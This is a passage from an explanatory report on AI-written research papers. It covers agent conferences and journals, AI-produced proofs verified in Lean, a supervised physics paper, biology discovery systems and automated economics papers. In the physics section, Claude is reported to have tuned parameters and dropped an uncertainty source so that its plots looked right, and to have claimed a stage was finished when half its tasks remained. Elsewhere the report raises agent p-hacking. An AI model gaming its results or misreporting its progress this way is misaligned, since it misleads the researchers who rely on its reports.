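The figure can't be applied to all 936 studies, because the disputed ones were probably weaker than average or at least easier to challenge. It is still a strong reason to run the code. The agents reportedly also found substantial errors in published papers by human researchers.

### The comparison with human preprints

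The researchers also compared 202 of the agents' papers with similar recent preprints by people. Two AI judges scored the papers out of 10 without being told who wrote them. The Russian technology site iXBT reports the average scores in *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом*.

| Criterion | Agents' papers | Human preprints |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
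| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The agents' high scores for rigour are weak evidence that their experiments were sound, because the judges rated the text and not the code. AI reviewers may also favour AI-written papers, as the Stanford Agentic Reviewer seems to.

The human papers were also preprints, and many preprints never pass peer review, so a higher score than theirs does not imply that a paper would meet a journal's standards.

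The lower scores for novelty and significance are more credible, because any bias in favour of AI-written text would have raised them. The gap was much wider in a separate count, which classed 89% of the human papers as introducing a genuinely new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' papers.

Oddly, a difference of 69 percentage points in new contributions corresponds to a difference of only 0.4 points in the novelty score. The judges may have given most papers about a 7 for novelty regardless of content. They may also have counted small variations as novel that did not qualify as new contributions under the other measure. Either way, the score of 7.05 makes the agents look closer to human researchers than the count of new contributions does.

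Without human direction, the agents tended to study small, freely available models and to make minor changes to existing tests. Times Higher Education quotes the researchers' view that better models will probably reduce coding errors, but that original questions will still depend on people. The experiment suggests that this dependence was real for agents in 2026. The laboratories' spending limits may be part of the reason, since small models and minor changes to tests are cheap to run, and some of the agents might have done more original work with larger budgets. But money is probably not the whole explanation, because Kirgis and colleagues' agents left more than half of their budget unspent.

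### Journals for AI-written papers

The new journals have so far produced less evidence about quality than the conferences. In *Why I Made a Journal for AI-Generated Papers*, César Hidalgo says he founded the Journal for AI-Generated Papers because researchers already use AI heavily but often conceal it. Its members vote each month on rules such as how many endorsements a paper needs to advance. Hidalgo does not much mind whether the journal lasts, and presents it mainly as a way to explore how institutions for such papers might work.

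At the Agentic Journal of Political Science, AI agents write the papers, review them and draft the editorial decisions. The 20 most recent papers on its site in early June 2026 were all replications, which check published studies or formal models, and all appeared under the same author name. The journal had accepted ten, and the other ten were with the editor. The site listed no rejections among these papers, but two numbers were missing from the sequence and could belong to rejected ones. Because the papers all list the same author and no humans reviewed them, the acceptances show little about whether political scientists would accept the work.

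Replication is still a sensible task for such a journal. An agent that reruns a published analysis can compare its result with a definite published one, and it does not have to come up with an original question, which is what the alphaXiv agents were weakest at.

Two conferences, Agents4Science and ICAIS, welcomed AI-written papers and rejected most of them. Their results give only limited support to the belief of some founders of new venues that many good AI-written papers already exist but have nowhere to be published. *aiXiv* (2025) makes this argument and introduces a platform where people and AI systems can submit proposals and papers for AI review.

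### A successor to Agents4Science

Zou said in March 2026 that the Stanford group would hold more conferences for AI agents, but in August the Agents4Science site still showed only the 2025 edition. The Indian research group Lossfunk and the university BITS Pilani organised their own successor, the Conference for AI Scientists (CAISc), for July 2026. CAISc's *Conference For AI Scientists* credits the Stanford event as its inspiration.

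CAISc's main change was to separate problems with checkable answers from open-ended research. The checkable problems in its *Call For Papers* include packing shapes into the smallest possible space and proving open conjectures in mathematics. For these problems, a program tests the solution against the best known result before a person reviews it. Open-ended papers go to a panel of AI reviewers and then to human experts, much as at Agents4Science. Authors in both tracks must state where and how people intervened.

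The separation is an improvement when a program can verify the result, such as a packing or a proof, because polished prose does not affect the check. Human reviewers still have to judge whether the problem was worth solving.

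## What has AI-written work achieved in mathematics and the natural sciences?

AI systems have recently solved mathematical problems far harder than those in a typical published paper, and software confirmed some of the proofs before any journal had reviewed them. They have achieved less in physics and biology. One physicist got a model to write a paper that he considers a real contribution, but he had to find its worst mistakes himself. In biology, AI systems can propose experiments and analyse the results, but people still do the laboratory work.

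### What a proof checker can settle

A written proof normally skips steps that its author expects readers to fill in. A referee has to decide whether they can, and these gaps often conceal errors. With a proof checker, the author writes the definitions, theorem and proof in a formal language such as Lean, and the program accepts the theorem only if every step follows from earlier steps or from a few basic axioms. The program rejects invented results like those in many AI-written computer science papers, however polished the prose.

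However, the program cannot check whether the formal statement expresses the intended question. A slightly wrong definition can turn a famous open problem into an easy one, and the program would accept a proof of the easy one. Someone still has to read the statement, though this is usually far less work than reading the proof.

### A five-page paper by Claude

An operator is a rule that moves the vectors in a space and preserves addition and scaling. A subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a vector out of it. For example, a rotation of ordinary space leaves its axis in place, so the axis is an invariant subspace. Such subspaces let mathematicians break a complicated operator into simpler pieces.

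In a complex vector space of finite dimension greater than one, every linear operator has an invariant subspace other than the two trivial ones, the zero vector alone and the whole space. The invariant subspace problem is whether this is also true of bounded operators and closed subspaces in ℓ², the standard Hilbert space. The vectors in ℓ² are infinite lists of complex numbers whose squared sizes have a finite sum, and they have lengths and angles as in ordinary geometry. Bounded operators cannot stretch vectors by more than a fixed factor, and closed subspaces contain the limits of their convergent sequences.

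Mathematicians had good reason to be wary of announced solutions. In 2013, Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof that the answer was yes, but withdrew it after a gap was found within days. In 2023, Per Enflo posted a paper with the same answer, which other mathematicians never validated.

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper that resolves the invariant subspace problem in the negative by constructing a bounded operator on ℓ² with no nontrivial closed invariant subspaces. The listed author is "Claude, Anthropic". According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), an internal research version of Claude found the proof on 14 November. Anthropic's researchers then read and confirmed the argument, and worked with Claude to improve the writing. The proof, though not all of the writing, thus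 appears to be the model's own work. It is unclear who chose the problem and how many others the model tried without success.

On 5 November, Claude read a construction that OpenAI had published for a weaker problem about hyperinvariant subspaces, and used it as a starting point. Two operators commute if applying them in either order gives the same result, and a subspace is hyperinvariant for an operator *T* if every operator that commutes with *T* maps it into itself. The problem is weaker because an operator without hyperinvariant subspaces can still have invariant ones.

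OpenAI's operator does have invariant subspaces, because of the way its parts fit together. It consists of blocks separated by projections that commute with the operator. If *P* is such a projection, then for any vector *x*

*T*(*Px*) = *P*(*Tx*),

so *T* maps every vector in the range of *P* to another vector in that range, which is therefore an invariant subspace. Claude removed this obstacle by linking copies of one block through small perturbations. Its operator is the limit of a sequence built from operators on larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces, and the proof shows that a nontrivial invariant subspace would lead to a contradiction.

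### How people checked the paper

The Lean version runs to 3,640 lines, according to CafeF's *AI tuyên bố giải được bài toán bế tắc hàng chục năm* (2026). Anthropic reports that this version leaves no step unproved and uses only three standard axioms, and that two outside checking programs accepted the main theorems. According to the company's files, the Lean version uses a weaker kind of limit for the operator than the paper does and has an extra factor of two in one estimate. Anthropic acknowledges that no machine has confirmed that the formal statement matches the written one.

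In *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), the website Go Check Yourself reports rebuilding the proof in isolation and running it through three checking programs, all of which accepted it. The auditors then traced every definition in the statement back to Lean's standard library and confirmed that the theorem concerns Hilbert spaces. This mattered because Enflo and Charles Read had already found counterexamples for Banach spaces, a broader class, in the 1980s, so a proof about those would not have been new.

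The auditors also removed the word "closed" from the theorem, and Lean correctly rejected the proof. The altered theorem is false because every operator *T* has invariant subspaces that are not necessarily closed. For any nonzero vector *x*, the finite linear combinations of *x*, *Tx*, *T*²*x* and so on form such a subspace. *T* maps it into itself, and it is always too small to fill an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space.

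As of 6 December, journal review was still pending. The mathematician Cătălin Badea had already published a step-by-step explanation of the construction, which is good evidence that specialists can follow it. Referees might still ask for changes, such as an explanation of where Enflo's 2023 argument goes wrong, which CafeF notes is missing from the paper. But a journal is unlikely to reject the paper for its mathematics, because the proof is correct and new, and it settles a question that had been open for decades.

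### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with an internal version of Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, states that the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers with real part 1/2. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions.

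People played a larger part here than in the invariant subspace paper. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge directed the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances involving some mathematics that he had not fully mastered.

After a day of checking, the organisations behind Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified both the statement and the proof of the classical hypothesis on 21 November. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, so nobody had to trust Anthropic's wording of the problem. Other programs then validated the proof.

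The formal proof has about 17 million lines, more than 4,600 times as many as the one for the invariant subspace problem. Alpöge also tried to produce a readable account but called the result an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

No journal is publicly known to have reviewed the Riemann proof, and referees would probably struggle to assess it in its present form. Andrew Granville, a number theorist at the University of Montreal, called the release "garbled" and argued that Alpöge should have prepared an intelligible exposition before announcing the result. This is a fair criticism of the proof as a paper, but it gives no reason to doubt the theorem. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has not decided whether to award the prize. Its president,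 Martin Bridson, said that its rules date from "a pre-AI era".

An earlier result by Claude shows that an AI-written proof can come with an explanation. An unreleased model was asked to attempt the Riemann hypothesis and failed, but it raised the proven minimum share of zeros that satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic reports that two of its mathematicians studied and validated the model's paper, then wrote a concise note explaining it to experts. The full proof has since made the bound obsolete.

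### Hundreds of papers at once

Famous solutions are weak evidence of what an AI system's typical mathematical paper is like. OpenAI provided a broader sample in October 2026, when it released 722 papers with solutions to about 300 open problems. Some specialists were astonished. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer says he found one of his own favourite techniques in the solutions to two very different problems, and calls those solutions "deeply creative".

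OpenAI has since retracted some of the papers because of mistakes, according to CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'*. Nobody can calculate a success rate without knowing how many papers were retracted and how many problems the model attempted but did not solve. The retractions are also a reason to ask whether a particular AI-written proof has passed a proof checker, rather than rely on the company's record with other problems.

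Opinions differ on how original such work is. Mohammed Abouzaid, a mathematician at Stanford University, argued in September that AI lets people prove more but doesn't widen the range of ideas they can explore, according to La Opinión's *Por qué la IA podría reescribir las matemáticas tal como las conocemos* (2026). Sauer's example partly fits this view because the technique was already his. But finding that a known technique applies to a distant problem is a common kind of mathematical creativity, and journals publish papers by humans that do the same.

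### The Fields medallists' objection

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies' pursuit of famous problems. They accepted that AI can solve major problems but argued that a solution is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. They wrote that the aims of the companies and of mathematicians "diverge profoundly" (quoted in French in Revue21's *Maths et IA*).

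The objection rests on how people usually solve problems. Someone who works on a hard problem for years normally develops new methods, explains them to colleagues and finds other uses for them, so a solution used to be good evidence that somebody had understood something. An AI system can produce a solution without any of this. Terence Tao, one of the signatories, wrote that the goal is reached but the lessons and new perspectives are missing, according to La Nación's *Si la IA resuelve por sí sola problemas complejos*.

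The Riemann proof is a clear example of the problem. Bryna Kra, a former president of the American Mathematical Society, also finds that the AI proofs she has examined obscure their ideas. But mathematicians can understand some AI solutions. Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney contrasts two results by Alpöge, described in Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026). In July, after a weekend of work with AI, Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a question about equations built from polynomials. Mathematicians quickly understood it and saw that they had been approaching the problem the wrong way. The second result, a month later, was enormous progress on Hadamard matrices, grids of 1s and −1s with a special symmetry, but there was no indication of how it had been achieved.

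People can also extract the ideas from an AI-written proof after it appears. One of OpenAI's October papers proved that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist. If these hypothetical zeros of certain L-functions did exist, prime numbers would behave very strangely, and number theorists had spent decades trying to rule them out. Within weeks, mathematicians were posting simpler versions of the proof. Ben Green of the University of Oxford obtained a particularly elegant one through conversations with OpenAI's Astra model, and Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, shortened the argument to three pages, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports.

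Bryce Kerr, who wrote another of the simplified proofs, told Quanta Magazine that he generally doesn't read AI papers directly. He asks a model for the main ideas, tries to fill in the details himself, and returns with questions when he gets stuck. The medallists are right that a solution no longer guarantees understanding, but these cases suggest that an AI-written solution can still be a good starting point. The main drawback is that somebody has to explain it, and being the first to solve a famous problem gives companies little reason to pay for that work.

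### Who is the author?

Anthropic listed Claude as the author on the invariant subspace paper, while OpenAI listed only itself on a paper about the Erdős unit distance problem, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane. Sebastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that the result was a company-wide achievement and that it would be unfair to name only the people who prompted the model and checked the proof, according to Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026).

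Most publishers follow guidance from the Committee on Publication Ethics, which does not allow AI tools as authors because they cannot take responsibility for the work. A journal with this policy would have to ask Anthropic to change the author listed on the invariant subspace paper, however good the proof is.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, similarly holds that credit and responsibility belong to people, and that AI may obscure the collective human labour behind a result but does not replace it. According to the newsletter Silicon Reckoner, the mathematician Timothy Gowers disagrees, arguing that an AI system should be able to count as an author if it read the literature and solved problems it found there by itself. A later post in the newsletter, *Quick clarification on authorship*, defends the declaration's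 rule as a political position that does not depend on a universal definition of an author and so cannot be refuted by a hypothetical case.

A proof checker partly weakens the argument from responsibility. Anyone can rerun the check on a formal proof, so readers do not need a person to vouch for its correctness. They still need someone to answer for whether the paper gives proper credit, which the checker does not examine.

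In September 2026, OpenAI's model solved the famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, in less than four days. Benjamin Antieau of Northwestern University points out that the model followed an approach other mathematicians had been developing for years. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster said they had come close to a solution earlier and raised the possibility of plagiarism, which OpenAI denies. The Royal Spanish Mathematical Society asked for a clear account of which ideas came from researchers and which from the tools, La Opinión reports.

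In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) argues that mathematical journals and conferences should require authors to disclose in detail how they used AI. This would give readers the information they need to assign credit themselves, though it would not settle who deserves to be called an author.

### A physics paper in 110 drafts

Physicists have no equivalent of Lean that can certify a whole paper. Matthew Schwartz, a theoretical physicist at Harvard University, tested what an AI system could do without one by supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through a research project over two weeks in December 2025. He then published an unusually detailed account of what went wrong.

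The project concerned collisions between electrons and positrons, which produce a spray of particles. A number called the C-parameter describes the shape of the spray, and physicists can predict how often each value should occur. The usual approximations give nonsensical results at one point in this distribution, a kink called the Sudakov shoulder. The task was to correct the prediction there by resummation, a method that adds up the largest terms from infinitely many steps of an approximation. Schwartz considered this suitable for a second-year graduate student and was confident he could do it himself.

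He first asked the leading models to write the whole paper from a single prompt, and all of them failed badly. He then set rules for a supervised attempt. He could give Claude only written instructions, and could not edit its files or paste in his own calculations. He could pass on calculations by GPT and Gemini if he had also directed those models only by text.

The three models planned 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude worked through the stages in about two and a half hours and wrote a summary of each task to consult later. It still needed supervision. After finishing only seven of the fourteen tasks in the first stage, it reported that it was ready for the second.

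By the end of the third day, Claude had produced a 20-page draft with equations, references and plots that agreed with a simulation. The draft looked professional, but when Schwartz read it closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make plots match instead of looking for the errors.

For the worst plot, Schwartz had asked Claude for a band that combined three sources of uncertainty in the prediction. Claude decided that one of them made the band too wide and left it out. It then altered the curve because it was not smooth enough, and the resulting plot looked just as a physicist would hope.

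A more serious error was in the factorisation formula, which splits the calculation into simpler parts. Every later result depended on this formula, and Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz did not notice at first because the formula looked natural, and he needed hours to establish that it was the problem. Once he told Claude which part was wrong and instructed it to derive that part again, Claude corrected the formula and recalculated the later results.

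Schwartz also had to tell Claude which standard tests to run, such as checking that the new result agrees with simpler ones where it should. Claude ran each test in about five minutes, while a student might have taken two weeks, and each one revealed more bugs. Checks by GPT and Gemini also helped, and GPT solved an integral that Claude could not. In a few cases, though, all three models missed the same terms.

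The paper appeared on 5 January 2026 after more than 110 drafts. Schwartz says it contains a new factorisation theorem and predictions that experiments can test, and that other physicists are using it. He estimates that the project would have taken him three to five months working alone, which would make the supervised version roughly six to eleven times faster.

This is one expert's account of his own paper, and he chose a problem whose method he already knew. It is still strong evidence that a model can do nearly all the calculation and writing for a serious physics paper under close supervision. It also suggests that reviewers who see only the manuscript could miss serious errors. The draft from the third day had plausible equations and excellent plots, and even Schwartz, who knew the subject and had followed the work, initially missed the central mistake.

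Schwartz wanted to list Claude as a co-author, but the preprint server's rules did not allow it. Instead, he wrote in the acknowledgements that Claude had done all the calculations and prepared the manuscript, and that he took full responsibility for the content.

### Why a correct calculation is not yet a paper

Schwartz compares the models to graduate students. In his view, they could do first-year coursework by about August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 had reached second-year level by December. He estimates, by what he calls blunt extrapolation, that models will reach the level of a PhD or postdoctoral researcher around March 2027. Second-year students usually start with well-defined projects, often follow-ups to earlier studies, with established methods and a clear endpoint. More advanced students have to choose their own direction, and sometimes realise that the original question was wrong.

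In a well-defined project, somebody has already decided what to calculate and has good reason to expect an answer. A researcher writing a paper has to choose a question, decide which approximations are acceptable, work out how to test the result and explain why it matters. Schwartz made most of these decisions for Claude. He thinks current models lack taste, by which he means a sense of which ideas are promising.

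Long projects also give errors more chances to accumulate. Suppose a paper depends on 102 steps, the number of tasks in Schwartz's plan, and a model gets each one right 98% of the time, independently. The chance that all are right is 0.98¹⁰², or about 13%. Good cross-checks would catch many errors, so the chance of a correct paper could be much higher. But the model has to choose the right checks and report the results honestly, and Claude Opus 4.5 did neither reliably.

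### Biology and the laboratory

Biological research also requires measuring what happens in cells, animals or patients, which no program can do by calculation alone. FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, built its system Robin to work with people who take these measurements. Robin searches the literature, proposes hypotheses and experiments, analyses the laboratory data, and then suggests what to test next.

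In 2025, Ghareeb and colleagues at FutureHouse reported that Robin had identified a possible treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. The system proposed helping a layer of cells behind the retina clear away waste, and suggested drugs that might do this. Ripasudil, which doctors already use for another eye disease, was a promising candidate in laboratory tests on cells. Robin also proposed a follow-up experiment on gene activity, and its analysis suggested that a protein that pumps fats out of cells might explain the drug's effect.

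The team credits Robin with all the hypotheses, experimental plans and data analyses, and with the data figures in the main text. People carried out the experiments. These experiments test Robin's idea much better than a reviewer's opinion of the manuscript does, but an effect on cells in a dish is still far from a treatment that works in patients.

Kosmos, a later system from the same group, starts with a dataset that people have collected. In a run of up to 12 hours, it reads about 1,500 papers and executes about 42,000 lines of code. Its final report links every statement to the code or publication behind it. Mitchener and colleagues described seven of its findings in 2025, in fields including neuroscience and materials science. Three matched results that human researchers had obtained but that Kosmos had not seen, which is useful evidence that it can reach sound conclusions by itself.

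Independent scientists checked individual statements from Kosmos's reports and judged 79% of them accurate. The rate was 86% for statements based on data analysis and 82% for those drawn from the literature, but only 58% for those that combined evidence into an interpretation. Interpretations matter most in a paper because they are usually its main claim. A biologist could use such a report for leads, but would have to check its conclusions before submitting them to a journal.

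Better models may improve the interpretations, but they will not remove the need for measurements. Schwartz notes that Claude cannot find out what is in a human cell by computation alone. Much experimental work also depends on manual skill, such as tightening a bolt by feel inside a cramped vacuum chamber or moving a laser beam by a fraction of a millimetre. He expects people to keep doing such work for the foreseeable future, because robotic hands with the necessary sense of touch are difficult and expensive to build.

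## What happens to AI-written papers in economics and management?

Economists and management researchers also depend on measurements, but much of their data is already public, so an AI system can do a whole study on a computer. In early 2026, a project at the University of Zurich produced 1,000 economics papers this way, and a later check found errors in every one. At *Organization Science*, a leading management journal, editors desk-rejected about 70% of the papers with mostly AI-written abstracts. No established social-science journal is publicly known to have accepted a fully automated paper.

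### Submissions to a management journal

In April 2026, four editors of *Organization Science* published *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of submissions and reviews the journal received from January 2021 to February 2026. They used the AI-text detector Pangram to score the abstracts of 6,957 first submissions and the full text of 10,389 reviews. A score near 0% indicates human-written text, and a score near 100% indicates AI-written text.

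The table covers papers submitted after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The last column, calculated from the journal's counts, leaves out papers that had gone to reviewers but had no recorded outcome.

| AI score of the abstract | Papers | Desk-rejected | Invited to revise | Invited to revise, among reviewed papers with an outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% | 22.6% |
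| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% | 24.5% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% | 15.3% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% | 15.3% |

An invitation to revise usually precedes acceptance but doesn't guarantee it. Papers with mostly AI-written abstracts received one about a quarter as often as papers with little or no AI writing. Most of that difference arose when editors decided which papers to send to reviewers. The gap was much smaller among papers that reached reviewers, though 46 of the 144 reviewed papers with mostly AI-written abstracts had no outcome yet.

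Papers with AI scores of 15–30% did at least as well as those below 15%, so light use of AI did no visible harm. Gartenberg and colleagues write that desk rejections were nearly 30 percentage points more common above a score of 30% than below it, but their own counts show a difference of 19 points (61.8% against 42.7%).

The journal also received 42% more submissions from January 2024 to November 2025 than from January 2022 to November 2023. Gartenberg and colleagues call the earlier period "before ChatGPT", although ChatGPT was available for about half of it. If AI was already adding submissions in 2023, the comparison understates the increase. But the number of submissions with little AI writing fell, so some of the AI-written papers probably came from authors who would have submitted something anyway.

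### Why the rejections don't prove that AI made the papers worse

Authors chose how much to use AI, and those who used it heavily may have had weaker papers to begin with. The journal desk-rejected papers from teams based entirely outside the main English-speaking countries about 32 percentage points more often than other papers. After Gartenberg and colleagues adjusted for where teams were based, the gap in desk-rejection rates between fully AI-written and fully human-written abstracts fell from 27 points to 19.

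In comparisons between papers by the same author, the remaining effect was no longer statistically significant. These comparisons are probably imprecise because they can include only authors who submitted papers with different amounts of AI writing. But they suggest that much of the gap reflects who uses AI.

Incentives may also affect who uses AI. Gartenberg and colleagues compared two similar groups of 48 business schools. After a 2005 ranking began counting papers in prestigious journals, the first group published much more in those journals, while the second group responded less. After ChatGPT appeared, submissions from the first group grew more, and the extra papers had AI-assisted abstracts. When they excluded schools in mainland China and Hong Kong, the difference between the groups in papers scoring above 70% was too small to distinguish from chance.

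False alarms by the detector can't explain the rejection rates. Even if Pangram wrongly flagged one human abstract in a thousand, only about five of the 473 papers in the top band would be there by mistake. (Pangram gave the team free research credits, but the low error rate comes from an independent evaluation.)

The AI use that the detector misses is a bigger problem. The main analysis scored only abstracts, and when Gartenberg and colleagues checked about 230 full manuscripts, some with low-scoring abstracts had a lot of AI writing in the body. Pangram also can't detect AI use in the research itself. Gartenberg and colleagues used AI to write code, outline sections and improve phrasing, and their own article scored 8.8%. An author could have a model do an entire study, then carefully rewrite the text and end up in the lowest band. Careless AI users are therefore probably overrepresented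 in the top band.

Editors may also have recognised AI prose and rejected papers partly for that reason. Gartenberg and colleagues think this unlikely for the period they studied but did not test it.

They also report that abstracts have become much harder to read, and that heavy AI use accounts for most of the change. Their main measure, Flesch Reading Ease, depends only on the length of sentences and words, so it is reasonable evidence of heavier prose but doesn't measure the quality of the research. By other measures, the AI-written abstracts were better, with fewer passive sentences and more specific details.

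The journal's AI-written reviews focused more on theory and less on data than human-written reviews of the same manuscript, even after allowing for each reviewer's habits. The worst faults in automated papers are often in the data and code, so these reviews are likely to miss them. Gartenberg and colleagues found no sign that AI-written reviews changed editors' decisions.

### How Project APE writes an economics paper

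The study of *Organization Science* covers papers whose authors may have used AI for anything from phrasing to the whole project. Autonomous Policy Evaluation (APE), a project led by the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott at the University of Zurich, offers cleaner evidence because AI agents do both the research and the writing. It aims to evaluate some of the many government policies that nobody has studied rigorously.

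The summary *Project APE* describes a system built around Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, with eleven models from seven providers to judge and criticise the work. A paper goes through these steps:

1. The agent looks for a policy that affected some people or places but not others, and other models rank its ideas.
2. It downloads real data, such as official statistics or surveys, from public sources. The system's rules forbid invented or simulated data.
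3. It writes programs in R, a statistical language, to estimate the policy's effect and produce tables and figures.
4. It drafts the paper, other models review the text and audit the code, and the agent revises.

One of the papers examined a Swiss ban on new second homes, which voters approved in 2012 for municipalities where they made up more than 20% of housing. Construction might have changed even without the ban, so a before-and-after comparison would not isolate its effect. Economists often address this with difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in an unaffected group from the change in the affected one.

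Suppose that construction investment in the affected municipalities falls from 100 to 95, while in the others it rises from 100 to 112. The estimated effect is

(95 − 100) − (112 − 100) = −17.

Without the ban, investment in the affected municipalities would presumably also have reached 112, so the ban reduced it by about 15%. These numbers are invented, but Hasenmaile reports in *Die Sicht des Raiffeisen Chefökonomen* that the agents' actual estimates were a 15% drop in residential construction and a 35% drop in commercial construction.

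The estimate is causal only if both groups would have changed similarly without the ban. This assumption can easily fail because municipalities with many second homes tend to depend on tourism. For example, the Swiss franc rose sharply in 2015, which made holidays in Switzerland more expensive for foreigners. If this discouraged building in tourist areas, a careless researcher would attribute the decline to the ban. Researchers can check whether the two groups followed similar trends before the ban, but not whether they would have continued to do so without it.

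Errors can also enter through the data. A program that assigns some municipalities to the wrong group will still run and produce a plausible number.

An agent can also p-hack, which means trying many analyses and reporting only the one that finds an effect. If a policy has no effect and each analysis has a 5% chance of wrongly finding one, the chance of at least one false finding in twenty independent analyses is about 64%. *AI is swallowing maths. Is economics next?*, an Economist article reprinted in Hindustan Times, reports a calculation by Nic Fishman and Gabriel Sekeres that guarding against p-hacking takes 50 checks for a human author and about 7,000 for an agent, because an agent can run so many more analyses.

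*HLER* (2026), which presents a rival system that keeps people involved, also faults APE for invented hypotheses and too few checks on whether a study is feasible. HLER's developers have an interest in criticizing APE, but a person who knows the data could catch such problems before the analysis starts.

### How the papers compare with published ones

APE enters its papers in a tournament against articles from two leading journals, the *American Economic Review* and the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite judges two papers at a time and picks the better one. *An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026) explains that the judge is not told which paper is AI-generated, and that the papers swap positions in case the judge favours whichever comes first. The judge is instructed to reward new questions and credible methods, even if a study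 finds no effect, and to penalise failed tests and shallow analysis.

The human papers won 82.9% of these comparisons. If the judge overrates AI-written papers, as some AI reviewers seem to, the real gap is wider. But the tournament also puts APE at a disadvantage, because it compares nearly all of APE's output with articles that top journals had accepted. It would have to include ordinary human submissions, some of them rejected, to show whether APE's papers would suit a less selective journal.

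*The Ideation Bottleneck* (Li, 2026) examined whether the gap came from the ideas or their execution, using 912 APE papers and 41 of the published ones. A model condensed each paper's idea into 120–150 words, leaving out the results. Two other models, trained on past publication decisions, estimated the probability that the idea was exceptional. The average probability was 47.1% for the human papers and 16.5% for APE's. Gemini scored the execution of the full papers out of 5, and the average was 4.38 for the human papers and 3.84 for APE's.

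To compare the two gaps, Li divided each by the typical spread of the scores, which gave 2.23 for ideas and 0.90 for execution. The two add up to 3.13, so Li attributes about 71% of the quality gap to ideas (2.23 / 3.13).

The direction of this result is more convincing than the percentage. The two models gave APE's ideas average chances of 31% and 2% of being exceptional, so the absolute scores mean little. The models also learned to judge ideas from the prestige of the journals that published them, and Li's human papers all came from prestigious journals. Some of the gap in idea scores may reflect how well the human authors had learned to present a question to those journals.

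Li's other findings help explain why the ideas scored poorly. About 74% of APE's papers used difference-in-differences, compared with 24% of the human papers, partly because APE is designed to search for policy changes that suit the method. APE's papers had about as many good robustness checks as the human ones but were much weaker at explaining why a policy had its effect.

Only seven of the 912 APE papers (0.8%) beat the median human paper on both ideas and execution. If the two qualities were unrelated, about a quarter of the human papers would do so.

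APE's agents also did better on well-studied subjects. In *Following the Crowd*, Zampa (2026) measured how closely the abstracts of 981 APE papers and 41 human ones each resembled their 100 nearest neighbours among about 1.7 million economics abstracts. APE papers in crowded areas scored higher in the tournament, while the human papers showed no such pattern. If the judge simply favoured familiar topics, familiar human papers should have scored higher too, but with only 41 human papers, Zampa could easily have missed such a pattern.

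### Errors in all 1,000 papers

APE's agents wrote about ten papers a day from January to April 2026. The team then stopped production to check them. Yanagizawa-Drott and his colleague Olaf Willner used an AI verifier, which they tested by planting errors in 100 papers. The first reasoning models found 30% of the errors, but by July the detection rate had reached 99%.

The verifier found an average of 4.3 errors or shortcomings per paper. All 1,000 papers had at least one, and 842 had at least one severe error, which in some cases invalidated the main result. Often the text, tables, code and data did not match, and some results could not be reproduced. In the paper on second homes, the text and a table gave different figures for the share of second homes in the two groups.

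Human reviewers confirmed 97% of the errors found in a sample of 100 papers, so false alarms are not a serious problem. But the verifier may have missed some errors. The 99% rate applies to errors that people planted, and *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which describes a similar test, warns that natural errors may be different. All the systems in that test struggled to find errors of omission. An agent that never considered the rise of the franc would have made this kind of error, so 4.3 errors per paper may be an underestimate.

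Published economics papers also contain mistakes. The Economist and Refine, a company that checks research, examined 100 papers accepted by the top five economics journals in 2026. AI models and a human reviewer found at least one grave error in 10% of them, compared with 84% of APE's papers. The Economist cautions against comparing the two rates directly. Refine recorded about 42 issues per paper, ten times as many as APE's verifier, so the two checks counted different things. The journal papers had also been through peer review, while APE's had been reviewed only by AI. Even so, different definitions are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

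Agents do better when a person has already designed the study. Hindustan Times reports that Benjamin Kohler of ETH Zürich and colleagues had AI reproduce 48 social-science papers from the raw data and a description of the method. When the results differed from the originals, the AI and the human authors were at fault about equally often, and the humans' share of the fault was larger with better models. This suggests that current agents can carry out a specified analysis about as reliably as published researchers. APE's agents also had to choose the question and the method, and to keep a whole paper consistent.

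Yanagizawa-Drott's team concluded that fully automated policy evaluation is still too unreliable, and APE warns against basing policy on its papers. Readers may ignore the warning. Hasenmaile, the chief economist of the Swiss bank Raiffeisen, describes the errors in detail, including the one in the paper on second homes, but still relies on that paper to argue that the ban destroyed investment.

### 380 finance papers in twelve hours

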